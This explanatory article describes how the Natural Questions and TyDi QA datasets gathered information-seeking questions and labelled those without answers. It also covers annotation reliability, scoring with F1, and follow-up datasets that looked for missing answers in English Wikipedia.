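# Natural Questions and TyDi QA: unanswerable questions from people seeking information, and their use as a test of robustness

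## What is an information-seeking unanswerable question?

Natural Questions and TyDi QA are datasets for training and testing question-answering systems. Each dataset pairs every question with a Wikipedia article and labels where the answer appears in the article, if it does. Google researchers published Natural Questions in 2019 and TyDi QA in 2020. Natural Questions contains about 323,000 English queries that people typed into Google's search engine. TyDi QA covers 11 languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Telugu and Thai, and the researchers recruited people to write its questions.

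In both datasets, people asked the questions before anyone looked for an article to go with them. The article doesn't contain the answer for about half of the questions in Natural Questions and more than half in TyDi QA. The researchers kept these questions, so a system must recognise when the article lacks an answer to do well on either dataset.

In *TYDI QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues call a question information-seeking when the person asking it wants to know the answer and does not know it yet. A quizmaster or schoolteacher, by contrast, already knows the answer and asks to find out whether someone else does. Most of the datasets that researchers built before 2019 consist of this second kind of question.

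### The reading-comprehension task

A reading-comprehension system receives a question and a text, called the context, and must answer the question from that text. In the extractive version of the task, the system must copy its answer from the context. It selects a stretch of text, called a span, by giving its start and end positions. Human annotators have marked the correct span beforehand, and the system is scored on how well its span matches theirs.

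The best-known extractive dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, which has more than 100,000 questions, each about a single paragraph from Wikipedia. In the first version, every question has an answer in its paragraph.

Around 2019, researchers usually built such a system from BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. In pretraining, BERT's developers had trained it to fill in blanked-out words in a large body of ordinary text, which required no labelled questions. To fine-tune it, a researcher adds a small output layer and continues training on question-answer pairs. The model takes the question and context together as one sequence. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the added layer computes one score for being the first token of the answer and another for being the last. The system finds the span with the highest sum of start and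 end scores, considering only spans whose end doesn't come before their start. A marker at the front of the sequence can stand for "no answer here". If the best span beats the marker's own score by a chosen margin, the system returns that span. Otherwise, it abstains by returning NULL.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) fine-tuned BERT on one graphics card to predict, from the question alone, whether an answer would exist. Each of the three passes through the training data took about 15 minutes for SQuAD 2.0, 30 for TyDi QA and 45 for Natural Questions.

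If every training question has an answer in its context, a fine-tuned system only needs to learn to rank spans against each other. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) blamed this guarantee for much of the brittleness of systems trained on the first SQuAD, because a model could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. Given a question about a date and a paragraph with one date, such a system will return that date.

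### Unanswerable from what?

Natural Questions includes the query "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd", which someone typed into Google. The dataset pairs it with the Wikipedia page on the second season of *This Is Us*, an American television series, but the annotators found no answer there. Asai and Choi later examined 450 of the dataset's unanswerable questions by hand and found an answer to this one elsewhere on the web (September 11, 2018).

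That question is clear and has a short, publicly available factual answer. "Unanswerable" therefore describes a question paired with a particular context, and a different context can change the label. The label also depends on how much of a page counts as context. TyDi QA's researchers removed tables and information boxes from their articles, while Natural Questions allows a table as an answer. A fact that appears only in a table can thus make a question answerable under Natural Questions' rules and unanswerable under TyDi QA's, even when the page is the same.

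Some questions have no answer in any context. Asai and Choi give the example "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", a year in which no Harry Potter film came out. An article might correct the questioner's mistake but couldn't supply a title. The label NULL covers both these questions and those whose answer is only missing from the given context, though a person would do well to reconsider the question in the first case and look elsewhere in the second.

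### Passage first or question first

A reading-comprehension dataset can be collected by starting with either the passages or the questions. For SQuAD, crowdworkers read a paragraph and then wrote questions about it. Questions written this way are rarely unanswerable except by mistake, because the writer can see the answer, so researchers who want unanswerable questions must ask for them. Rajpurkar and colleagues did so for SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. Crowdworkers wrote each one after reading the paragraph, with the aim of making it look answerable from the text.

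In both Natural Questions and TyDi QA, each question was asked before it was paired with an article. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries from Google's logs, ran each through the search engine and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. TyDi QA used questions written for the dataset instead of search queries. Its writers saw only the first 100 characters of an article, to prompt their curiosity, and wrote questions that those characters did not answer. A Google search for each question then supplied the article.

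When questions are written before a page is found to answer them, some turn out to be unanswerable without anyone designing them that way. A search engine returns the page that seems to fit best, but that page may cover the right subject and still lack the answer. Clark and colleagues consider this natural, because people with a real question do not know where, or whether, they will find the answer. Asai and Choi counted the unanswerable questions in the training portion of each dataset and measured the average length of the context.

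| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came first | Paragraph | Question | Question |
| Source of the questions | Crowdworkers who had read the paragraph | Users of Google's search engine | Recruited writers who had seen 100 characters of an article |
| Average paragraphs in the context | 1 | 131 | 41 |
| Unanswerable | 33% | 50% | 60% |

NewsQA, a dataset about CNN news stories, doesn't fit either order exactly. Its question writers saw a summary of each story but not the story itself. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that 9.5% of their questions had no answer in the full text, a far smaller share than in the question-first datasets, presumably because the summaries led writers to ask about what the stories contained. The final dataset excludes these questions.

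### Wrong answers and how to count them

A person who asks an information-seeking question can't easily notice a wrong answer, unlike a teacher, who already knows the right one. Someone who asks for a release date and gets the wrong one has no reason to keep looking. If the system returns NULL instead, the person knows the question is still unanswered and can try another source.

Asai and Choi tested a system on the query "who sang the song angel of my life", paired with a document about a different song, "My Life" by Billy Joel. The system answered "Billy Joel" with a high confidence score. The document shared the words "my life" and "song" with the query and contained a singer's name. The high score makes the error worse, because confidence scores are the obvious way to decide which answers to withhold.

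Suppose a system gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one, and scores 0 for abstaining. If its answer is correct with probability *p*, giving it scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). The system should therefore answer only when *p* is above 50% if *c* is 1, and only above 80% if *c* is 4. This rule works only if the system estimates *p* accurately. A system that puts *p* at 95% for "Billy Joel" will give that answer under either penalty, even if the true probability is much lower.

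Researchers usually score systems without fixing a price, by means of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the answerable questions that the system answers correctly. F1 combines the two into one figure, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has ten questions, six of them answerable. A system answers five and abstains on the other five. Three of its answers are correct, one is the wrong span for an answerable question, and one responds to a question that has no answer in its context. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, recall is 3/6, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.55. If the system had also abstained on the two questions it got wrong, precision would be 1, recall would still be 0.50, and F1 would be 0.67. A second system that answers all ten questions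 and gets four right finds one more correct answer than the first, but its precision is only 0.40 and its F1 is 0.50. Correct abstentions don't add to these scores directly, but they avoid wrong answers that would lower precision.

F1 has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. SQuAD's scoring computes an F1 for each question by comparing the words of the system's answer with the words of the annotator's. If the annotator marked "September 11, 2018" and the system returns "September 2018", both of the system's words are correct (precision 1) and it has found two of the annotator's three words (recall 0.67), so the F1 is 0.80. The score for the whole dataset is the average over questions.

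### Earlier questions from search logs

Natural Questions was not the first dataset to use search queries or to keep some that had no answer. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a question-answering track from 1999. Its context was a whole collection of newspaper and newswire articles. For the 2000 round, the organisers drew on the logs of the Encarta encyclopedia and the Excite search engine. According to NIST's *Source of Questions*, they used 186 Encarta questions unchanged, developed 314 more from Excite queries, and added 193 rewordings. As in Natural Questions, the questions were written without reference to the documents, but assessors then checked that each had an answer in the collection and removed those that did not.

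In 2001 the organisers stopped guaranteeing that the collection held an answer to every question, and a system could now respond "NIL" to indicate that it held none. The questions for the main task came from the logs of MSNSearch and Ask Jeeves, according to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002). In her overview of the track in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), Ellen Voorhees gave realism and difficulty as the reasons for the new conditions. The University of Montreal's QUANTUM system, one of the entrants, decided whether to respond NIL by looking for a sharp drop in score between one candidate answer and the next.

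NIL was the correct response for 49 questions, which NIST's *Main Task* (2002) describes as having "no known correct answer". While preparing the questions, the assessors had searched the collection and found no answers to these 49 or to some others, for which participants then found correct answers. The label therefore meant only that people who could not read everything had searched and found no answer, and a better search could overturn it.

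*WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) used a far smaller context, the summary section of a Wikipedia page. It took 3,047 questions from Bing's query logs, choosing only queries that at least five users had issued and that had led to clicks on Wikipedia. Those clicks determined the page, and the sentences of its summary became the candidate answers. Three crowdworkers per question judged whether any of these sentences answered it. For 1,805 questions (59%), none did. Answers further down the page did not count, which probably explains a good part of that figure.

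Earlier datasets of this kind had discarded such questions. Yang and colleagues kept them for a task they named answer triggering, in which a system first determines whether any candidate sentence is correct and, if so, selects one. Their best system from the ordinary sentence-selection task reached a precision of 26% and a recall of 37%, for an F1 of about 31%. Adding the question's length as an input raised F1 slightly, to 32%, without using any more information from the page.

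MS MARCO is a larger dataset that Microsoft also built from Bing queries. Its first release had about 100,000 questions, and by 2018 it had just over a million, each with about ten web passages retrieved by Bing. Human editors wrote an answer from the passages in their own words, or marked the question as unanswerable, in which case a system should return "No Answer Present". In *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) justified keeping these questions by arguing that a system should recognise when its information is insufficient or conflicting.

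MS MARCO's freely worded answers made it hard to score, since two correct answers may share few words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues criticized its makers for this and for publishing no measure of annotation quality. The second criticism is more serious for unanswerable questions, because a question gets the same label whether the editor overlooked an answer or correctly found none.

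## How does Natural Questions turn search queries into questions with and without answers?

### Choosing the queries

Natural Questions started from Google's query logs, where many entries aren't questions, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues needed an automatic way to pick out the questions. They began with queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short period. They preferred long queries because these are more complex and make a harder test. From these they sampled queries that matched at least one of five grammatical patterns. The table gives the patterns with the researchers' examples, and its first two rows are variants of a single pattern.

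| The query contains | Example |
|---|---|
| "Who", "when" or "where" at the start, then a form of "do" or a modal verb such as "can" | where does the nature conservancy get its funding |
| "Who", "when" or "where" at the start, then a form of "be" or "have", with another verb later on | who is the song killing me softly written about |
| "Who" at the start, then any verb except a form of "be" | who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s |
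| Several entities, plus an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner | (none) |
| A category phrase directly after a preposition or relative clause | how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio |
| A category phrase at the end, and no preposition or relative clause | american comedian on have i got news for you |

An entity here is a named thing, such as a person, a place or a film, and a determiner is a word like "the" or "every". A category phrase names a kind of thing, such as "comedian". The researchers had compiled a list of these phrases using Hearst patterns, wordings like "fruits such as apples" that link a thing to its category.

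Kwiatkowski and colleagues give no example for the pattern with several entities. One of the dataset's questions, "how old was demi lovato when she did camp rock", seems to fit it, since it names a singer and a film and contains an adjective and two verbs. Their last example doesn't fit its own pattern because it contains the preposition "on", so the written patterns only roughly describe what passed the filters. The researchers inspected the data by hand and found that the filters accepted most questions except those beginning with "how to".

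The query "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo" went through the whole procedure. It passed the filters because it has eight words and starts with "who" followed by "lives".

### Finding a page

The researchers paired each remaining query with the highest-ranked Wikipedia page among Google's first five results, and dropped queries that had no such page. They paired the query about the palace with the article "Tokyo Imperial Palace".

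At this point nobody had checked whether the page contained an answer, and some of the pairings were poor. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) report in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that the query "when did the salvation army come to australia" was paired with the page on Safe Schools Coalition Australia, whose title shares only the country with the query. All five annotators who later labelled this pair marked it NULL.

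The complete dataset includes the HTML of the pages that the annotators saw, according to Google, so later edits to Wikipedia can't change whether a question is answerable within the dataset.

### What the annotator decides

About 50 annotators labelled the pairs. Each pair went to a single annotator, who took it through three stages in an average of 80 seconds.

The annotator first judged the question good or bad without seeing the page. A good question asks for a fact, and the answer is an entity or an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, asks for an opinion, depends on a clearly false assumption, or doesn't clearly ask for factual information. If the annotator judged the question bad, they labeled it NULL and stopped there.

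For a good question, the annotator then opened the page and looked for a long answer, meaning the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item from which a reader could completely infer the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues elsewhere describe it as the smallest such element. The two descriptions are compatible if annotators chose the earliest of several separate passages, but chose a list item over the whole list when the item was enough. If no single element was enough, the annotator marked "no answer".

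Finally, the annotator looked in the long answer for a short answer, which could be one or more entities, "yes", or "no", if there was one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", it is "no". For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", the long answer is a paragraph explaining that a queen adds R for *Regina* to her name, and there is no short answer.

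The question about the palace clearly asks for a fact. One paragraph of the article describes the palace as the main residence of the Emperor of Japan and mentions the private residences of the Imperial Family. An annotator chose this paragraph as the long answer and "The Imperial Family" as the short one, and four of the researchers agreed that both were correct. Even so, when 25 people labelled the same question and article, two returned NULL and only three marked exactly those words as the short answer.

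Eighty seconds isn't enough to read a Wikipedia article. In *Summary-Oriented Question Generation for Informational Queries*, Yin, Small and colleagues (2020) report that pages in the training data average 8,407 tokens, which would take most people about half an hour to read. When they announced the dataset, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote that annotators read through an entire page as they would if the question had been their own. But people usually skim when they have a question of their own, so the annotators must have skimmed too. A NULL label on a good question therefore means that someone searched the page briefly and found no sufficient answer.

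### The label as a random draw

Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the procedure as sampling from a probability distribution:

p(l, q, d) = p(q, d) × p(l | q, d)

Here q is a question, d is a document (the Wikipedia page) and l is the long answer, which may be NULL. The left-hand side is the probability of drawing a given combination of the three. On the right, p(q, d) is the probability that the query selection and Google search produce this question with this page, and p(l | q, d) is the probability that a random annotator from the pool gives the pair the label l.

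The search determines which pairs are possible. Let p_b(q) be the probability of drawing query q before the search, and let s(q) be the highest-ranked Wikipedia page among its first five results. If b is the total probability of all the queries that have such a page, then

p(q, d) = p_b(q) / b if d = s(q), and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by b makes up for the queries the researchers dropped, so the probabilities of the remaining pairs add up to 1. If a fifth of the sampled queries had no Wikipedia page in the top five, b would be 0.8 and each remaining query would become 1.25 times as likely. Because s(q) is a single page, the procedure never pairs a question with both an article that answers it and one that doesn't.

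Because of the factor p(l | q, d), the label depends partly on chance. If 23 of 25 annotators find a long answer to the question about the palace, a single annotator will return NULL about 8% of the time. Most questions in the dataset have only one annotator.

The share of questions that have a long answer is the sum of p(l, q, d) over every combination in which l is not NULL. It depends on what people typed, but also on Google's ranking, the contents of Wikipedia and how careful the annotators were. A better search engine could raise it even if the questions stayed the same.

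### How many questions have an answer

The dataset has 307,373 training examples, 7,830 development examples that researchers use to tune and compare their systems, and 7,842 test examples that Google withheld. One person annotated each training example, and five different people annotated each development and test example. That makes about 386,000 annotations, or about 8,600 hours of work at 80 seconds each.

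Annotators identified a long answer for 49% of the examples, and a short answer or a "yes" or "no" for 36%. The other 51% have neither. Kwiatkowski and colleagues break down the training data by the point at which the annotator stopped:

| Outcome | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no long answer on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |
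| Long answer and "yes" or "no" | 1% |

Among the questions that annotators judged good, 43% (37 out of 86) had no long answer on the page. Annotators who rejected the question before seeing the page produced 27% (14 out of 51) of all NULL labels. A system that only has to return short answers should abstain on 64% of the questions, because 13% have a long answer but no short one, in addition to the 51% labeled NULL.

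Paragraphs make up 73% of the long answers, tables and table rows 20%, and lists and list items 6%. Many of the answers are near the top of the page. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a program that always returns the first paragraph, and it found an accepted long answer for 38% of the answerable development questions. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, saw the same tendency and took advantage of it by giving their system the position of each paragraph, table and list. Wikipedia articles usually open with a summary, which explains much of this, but the instruction to choose the earliest sufficient element must also have favored answers near the top.

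### Three cases under one label

Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the unanswered questions because they consider deciding whether to answer "a core part of the question answering task". According to their announcement of the dataset, a system must first decide whether the question is defined well enough to be answerable, and then whether any part of the page contains all the information needed. The dataset uses a single label, NULL, for a negative decision at either step, and this label covers three cases.

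Some queries are flawed in themselves and couldn't be answered from any Wikipedia page. Among queries that all five annotators had marked NULL, Kim and colleagues found "what kind of vw jetta do i have", which depends on who is asking, "what is the perfect height for a model", which asks for an opinion, and "where do you go my lovely full version", which is a search for a song rather than a question.

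In other cases the question is good but its answer isn't on the page, as with the Salvation Army's arrival in Australia.

The page may also contain all the information, but in several places. A long answer must be a single element, so a question whose answer combines two separate paragraphs gets NULL. Asai and Choi give the example "how many states in india have at least one international border", which requires information from more than one paragraph or article. A system that correctly combined the information would still be marked wrong, because the expected output is NULL.

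Two annotators can both follow the instructions and mark the same question NULL for different reasons. Kim and colleagues discuss "what is the stock symbol for mars candy", which has no answer because Mars is not a publicly traded company. An annotator who knew this could call the question bad because it depends on a false assumption. An annotator who didn't know it might call the question good, then find no stock symbol on the page.

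The released data do not record the reason for a NULL annotation. For each annotation, Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide only the position of the long answer, the position and text of any short answers, and a value for "yes" or "no", so anyone who wants to know the reason has to go back to the question and the page.

Later descriptions of the label often mention only one of the three cases. Alberti and colleagues, who had all worked on Natural Questions, write that when both answers are empty "there is no answer on the page at all". *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives the same definition. This definition doesn't fit bad questions, because the annotator judged them without looking at the page, and it is wrong about answers spread over several paragraphs.

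Merging the cases affects what a system can learn. BERT can't process a whole article, so Alberti and colleagues cut each page into overlapping windows of up to 512 tokens, about 30 per question. They used "no answer" as the correct output for every window that didn't contain the annotated answer. About 98% of the windows fell into this group, and they kept only one in fifty of those for training. Their system learned to give the same output for an incomprehensible query, for a clear query with the wrong page, and for a clear query with the wrong part of the right page.

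### What the filters leave out

The eight-word minimum excludes most searches. According to MarketingProfs, the company Semrush analysed 160 million popular search keywords and found that 51% of the searches had one or two words, 43% had three to five, and 6% had six to nine. These figures probably understate the share of long queries, since many of those are too rare to count as popular. Many short queries aren't questions, but the minimum also excludes some that clearly are, such as "who founded google", which the documentation of Natural Questions uses to illustrate its data format.

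"How to" questions ask for instructions, and Wikipedia contains few of them, so including more of these questions would probably have increased the share of NULL labels. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest including both "how to" questions and shorter queries in future datasets.

Natural Questions keeps a query only if a Wikipedia page is among the first five search results. This removes queries far from anything Wikipedia covers, nearly all of which would have been unanswerable from a Wikipedia page. But a query stays if a related page ranks high enough, even when no encyclopedia is likely to answer it. One of the unanswerable questions that Kim and colleagues studied is "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel". Wikipedia describes the animal but not where to buy one. The filter sometimes fails, as with the Salvation Army query, but it favours unanswerable questions whose page is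 at least about the right subject. These are harder to recognise as unanswerable than questions paired with random pages.

Google's ranking also affects which questions count as answerable. Annotators use automatic tools to find answers to information-seeking questions, and *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) warns that this can moderately bias a dataset towards what the tools return. In Natural Questions, a question whose answer is on Wikipedia is labelled NULL if Google ranks another Wikipedia page higher and that page lacks the answer.

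The grammatical patterns also affect the mix of questions. They explicitly cover "who", "when" and "where", while a query that begins with "is" or "did" passes only if it contains the right entities or category phrases. This may be one reason why only about 1% of the examples have "yes" or "no" as their answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, wanted more of these questions and repeated the procedure with a different filter, which selected queries whose first word was on a list of 13, such as "did", "is" and "can". They collected about 13,000 yes/no questions and added 3,000 from the training data of Natural Questions. Such questions are therefore less scarce in Google's logs than Natural Questions might suggest. BoolQ has no unanswerable questions, because it includes only those that annotators answered with "yes" or "no".

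Natural Questions requires several people to have entered the same query within a short period, which probably favours current topics. It includes "when does season 15 of ncis come out" and "when does the second season of shooter start", both about American television series. People ask such questions most before the release, when Wikipedia may not yet give the date.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues divided the questions at random into training, development and test data, and 79% of the pages in the development data also appear in the training data. Development scores therefore mostly measure how well a system handles new questions about pages it saw in training.

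## How does TyDi QA collect such questions without search logs?

TyDi QA uses questions from recruited writers instead of search queries. The writers had to ask things they didn't know, like people searching Google, so Clark and colleagues needed a way to prompt their curiosity.

### Writing a question from a prompt

The prompt was the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in the writer's own language, usually enough to name the subject and start defining it. Writers could ask anything they wanted to know, even if it wasn't about the article, as long as the prompt didn't answer it. Clark and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Apple is a fruit", after which a writer might ask "What disease did Steve Jobs die of?" In their announcement of the dataset, they suggest that a passage about ice might lead someone to ask who invented popsicles, and they compare this to the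 way a scene in a film or a dog on the street makes people wonder about something.

The writers had few other rules, but the researchers discouraged opinion questions ("What is the best kind of gum?") and conversational questions ("Who is your favorite football player?"). They sampled questions from every writer and asked native speakers whether the wording was fluent, but they accepted small typos because real users make them too.

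TyDi QA also compares 100 questions with their prompts. None of the prompts answered its question, and every question shared one or two words with its prompt, usually the name of the article's subject. The Steve Jobs question shares no words with "Apple is a fruit", so it shows how far writers were allowed to depart from a prompt, but most evidently stayed closer. The finished dataset leaves out the prompts, so systems never receive them.

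### Finding an article and marking the answer

The researchers ran a Google search for each question, restricted to Wikipedia in the question's language, and took the top result. This search returns the nearest article even if nothing on Wikipedia comes close to answering the question, so TyDi QA can keep questions that Natural Questions' top-five filter would have removed.

TyDi QA takes the text of each article from a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia. It leaves out tables, long lists and infoboxes (the panels of facts beside an article) because the researchers wanted to test how systems handle prose.

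An annotator then looked for the passage answer, the paragraph that best answered the question. If no paragraph answered it on its own, the annotator marked the question as having no answer. Otherwise, they looked within the paragraph for the minimal answer, the shortest piece of text that satisfactorily answered the question. This is ideally one to three words, but for "What is an atom?" it can be most of a sentence. For a yes/no question, the annotator chose "yes" or "no" instead. Some questions have a passage answer but no minimal answer.

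Annotators had to score at least 90% on a training task before they could start, and they repeated the task throughout the project to keep their habits from changing. Much of the training covered where a minimal answer should begin and end. For example, the answer should leave out function words, and it should not be a full sentence even when it is a definition.

One annotator labeled each of the 166,916 training questions, and three labeled each of the 37,421 development and test questions. A separate group checked the questions and minimal answers in the development and test data, except in Finnish and Kiswahili (Swahili). They rejected questions that a native speaker obviously hadn't written and answers that were obviously wrong.

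### How accurate the labels are

Linguists experienced in collecting language data judged 200 examples from the Finnish and Russian development data. They rated 92% of the passage answers and 93% of the minimal answers correct, but only 85% of the NULL labels. In every wrong NULL, the annotator had missed an answer. This happened in articles of under 1,000 words as well as in articles of 3,000, so Clark and colleagues conclude that length alone can't be the cause. They suggest that some answers are hard to match to their questions. For example, one Finnish question asks who invented the days of the week (*viikonpäivät*). The article says that the "seven-day week" (*seitsenpäiväinen viikko*) probably comes from Babylonia, and a hurried reader scanning for *viikonpäivät* could miss that.

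The 85% figure probably doesn't hold for every language. Suppose annotators miss one in ten of the answers that exist. In Finnish and Russian, about 56% of questions have a marked passage answer, so about 62% would actually have one. The missing 6% would make up about 14% of the NULL labels, close to the 15% that the linguists found. In Kiswahili, only 24% of questions have a marked passage answer. At the same miss rate, annotators would miss answers to fewer than 3% of all questions, and under 4% of the NULL labels would be wrong. If annotators were equally careful in every language, NULL labels are probably most reliable in the languages that have the most of them.

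### Why the questions are not translations

Clark and colleagues decided against translating English questions into the other ten languages. Two datasets from 2019, MLQA and XQuAD, had used translation for SQuAD-style questions. The team objected that translators tend to keep the original word order or write more formally than usual. Translated text resembles English more than ordinary text does, so a system trained mostly on English may score better on it than on questions from native speakers.

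The TyDi QA paper also objects to translated questions because people who speak different languages ask about different things. One person writing questions in Bengali asked "What does sapodilla taste like?", about a fruit that is much more common in India than in the United States. This objection matters more for unanswerable questions, because if the Bengali questions were translated from English, the share without an answer would show how well Bengali Wikipedia covers the interests of English speakers.

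The languages are hard to compare, however, because each has its own questions, articles and annotators. For this reason, Clark and colleagues warn against comparing a system's scores across languages. The same caution applies to the share of questions that have an answer.

### How many questions have an answer

This share varies widely, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the amount of content in each language's Wikipedia. *Mr. TyDi* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) divided the same Wikipedia snapshots into passages to turn the dataset into a test of search engines, and its passage counts can be used to check this explanation.

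| Language | Passage answer | Minimal answer | Passages in that Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76% | 69% | 2.1 million |
| Russian | 64% | 51% | 9.6 million |
| Thai | 54% | 43% | 0.6 million |
| English | 50% | 42% | 32.9 million |
| Finnish | 49% | 41% | 1.9 million |
| Japanese | 41% | 32% | 7.0 million |
| Bengali | 38% | 35% | 0.3 million |
| Indonesian | 38% | 34% | 1.5 million |
| Telugu | 28% | 27% | 0.5 million |
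| Korean | 26% | 22% | 1.5 million |
| Kiswahili | 24% | 22% | 0.1 million |

These percentages come from the table of statistics in Clark and colleagues' paper. In the text, they write that 46% to 82% of questions cannot be answered from the article paired with them, but the table implies that 24% to 76% lack a passage answer and 31% to 78% lack a minimal answer. The final journal version has the same mismatch. The table is the better guide because it gives a figure for every language.

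The amount of content in each Wikipedia explains part of the spread. Kiswahili has the smallest Wikipedia and the lowest share of questions with a passage answer, while Russian is second highest on both measures. Across all 11 languages, the rank correlation between the number of passages and this share is about 0.66, where 1 would mean that both put the languages in the same order. But English Wikipedia has 17 times as many passages as Finnish Wikipedia, and the share is almost the same for both languages. Thai and Telugu have Wikipedias of nearly equal size, yet the share for Thai is almost twice as high.

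### Trying the unanswered questions on English Wikipedia

If small Wikipedias cause many of the NULL labels, a larger Wikipedia should contain answers to some of the same questions. Asai, Kasai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *XOR QA* with seven of the languages. They randomly chose 5,000 questions from each language's training data for which annotators had found no passage answer, and used unanswered questions from the development data as their test set. Professional translators translated all of these questions into English.

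Google then returned up to ten English Wikipedia articles per question, with 387 paragraphs on average. A ranking model picked out five paragraphs for the annotators to read first. If these didn't contain the answer, the annotators went on to the others and earned a bonus for finding answers there. About 30% of the answers came from outside the first five paragraphs.

One person asked in Korean who was prime minister of France in 1993. The answer, Édouard Balladur, was in an English article about his former budget minister. In Arabic, 82% of the questions in the development data already had a short answer. Annotators found an English answer for 58% of the rest, which raised the share with an answer to 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.58, or about 92%. The share rose from 42% to 82% in Bengali and from 50% to 72% over all seven languages. The shares before English answers were added are higher than those for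 minimal answers in the table above, probably because Asai and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of its three annotators had marked an answer.

English Wikipedia clearly contains many of the missing answers. But the annotators had up to ten articles to search instead of one, and some of the gain must come from that. A Korean reader with ten Korean articles might have found some of the answers too. Isolating the effect of language would have required giving annotators just as many articles in the original language.

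The share of questions with answers also depended on the number of annotators. Asai and colleagues divided each language's 5,000 questions into 4,500 for training, with one annotator each, and 500 for development, with two. In Finnish, annotators found short answers for 46% of the training questions and 72% of the development questions. The share was higher with two annotators in all seven languages. Since both groups came from the same random sample, most of the Finnish gap must be due to how thoroughly the annotators searched.

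Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues (2023), in *AfriQA*, later did the same for Kiswahili, which Asai and colleagues had not included. They lightly edited questions that had gone unanswered in TyDi QA and found answers to 66% of them on English Wikipedia. For nine other African languages, they collected new questions with TyDi QA's method, using 250-character prompts, and searched English or French Wikipedia for the answers. Two of these languages, Fon and Bemba, have no Wikipedia, so the question writers saw French or English prompts about Benin or Zambia. Of the 12,239 questions in the whole dataset, 27% have no answer. The share ranges from 12% in Twi to 41% in Bemba, even though annotators searched English Wikipedia for both.

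### The same method in ten more language varieties

In *TyDi QA-WANA*, Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) followed the original procedure more closely. They collected 28,197 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa. Question writers saw the first 150 characters of an article. A Google search restricted to the relevant Wikipedia edition then supplied one article per question, and the researchers discarded any question for which the search returned nothing. Before labelling, annotators took a quiz on 21 English examples until they scored above 90%, rereading the instructions between attempts. They then labelled practice examples until the researchers were satisfied with their work.

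As in TyDi QA, three annotators labelled each development and test question, and the majority decided whether it had an answer. For a question in Azerbaijani about when Ukraine adopted its first constitution, one annotator chose "28 June", the date of Ukraine's Constitution Day. The other two found no answer, so the question counts as unanswerable.

| Variety | No minimal answer | Average article length |
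|---|---|---|
| Tajik | 83% | 37,000 bytes |
| Armenian | 77% | 119,000 bytes |
| Algerian Arabic | 70% | 92,000 bytes |
| Azerbaijani | 68% | 48,000 bytes |
| Iraqi Arabic | 66% | 91,000 bytes |
| Turkish | 51% | 36,000 bytes |
| Jordanian Arabic | 51% | 114,000 bytes |
| Egyptian Arabic | 49% | 131,000 bytes |
| Hebrew | 49% | 75,000 bytes |
| Farsi | 48% | 73,000 bytes |

Riley and colleagues believe the high figures are mainly due to small Wikipedias. When there are fewer articles, the search is more likely to return an irrelevant one, and shorter articles are less likely to contain the answer.

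Their own figures give reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The articles for all four Arabic varieties come from the same Wikipedia, written in Modern Standard Arabic, so its size can't explain why the share of questions without an answer runs from 49% to 70%. In TyDi QA's Arabic questions, the share was only 31%. The search may work less well for some dialects, some groups of writers may have asked about more local subjects, or some annotators may have been stricter. Article length is no better an explanation. Armenian articles are more than three times as long as Turkish ones in bytes, and about 1.6 times as long in letters if each Armenian letter takes two bytes, but far more Armenian questions lack an answer.

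### Requested curiosity and real searches

People usually type a query into Google because they want the answer, whereas TyDi QA's question writers asked questions because that was their task. The researchers could check that a question was fluent and that the prompt didn't answer it, but they had to trust that the writer was interested in the answer.

Some of the Telugu questions may not come from people seeking information. Asai and colleagues noticed that questions such as "what is the pin code of X mandal?" occur very often in the Telugu data, with a different district name each time. A pin code is an Indian postal code and a mandal is a local administrative district. Someone might well want to know one of these codes, but a long series of such questions looks more like a quick way to produce questions. They are also often unanswerable, because Telugu Wikipedia covers little and English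 Wikipedia usually doesn't describe these districts in such detail. This probably helps explain why English Wikipedia supplied short answers for only 21% of the unanswered Telugu questions in the test set, compared with 50% to 69% in the other six languages. A few writers who reuse a template can therefore noticeably change the figures for a whole language.

The prompts also influence what people ask. Someone who has just read the opening of an encyclopedia article will probably ask an encyclopedic question, whereas Natural Questions also includes queries such as where to buy a flying squirrel. Because TyDi QA's rules discourage opinions and personal questions, it should contain fewer of the flawed queries that annotators rejected in Natural Questions. This makes its NULL labels easier to interpret, but gives models less practice with the muddled questions that real users type.

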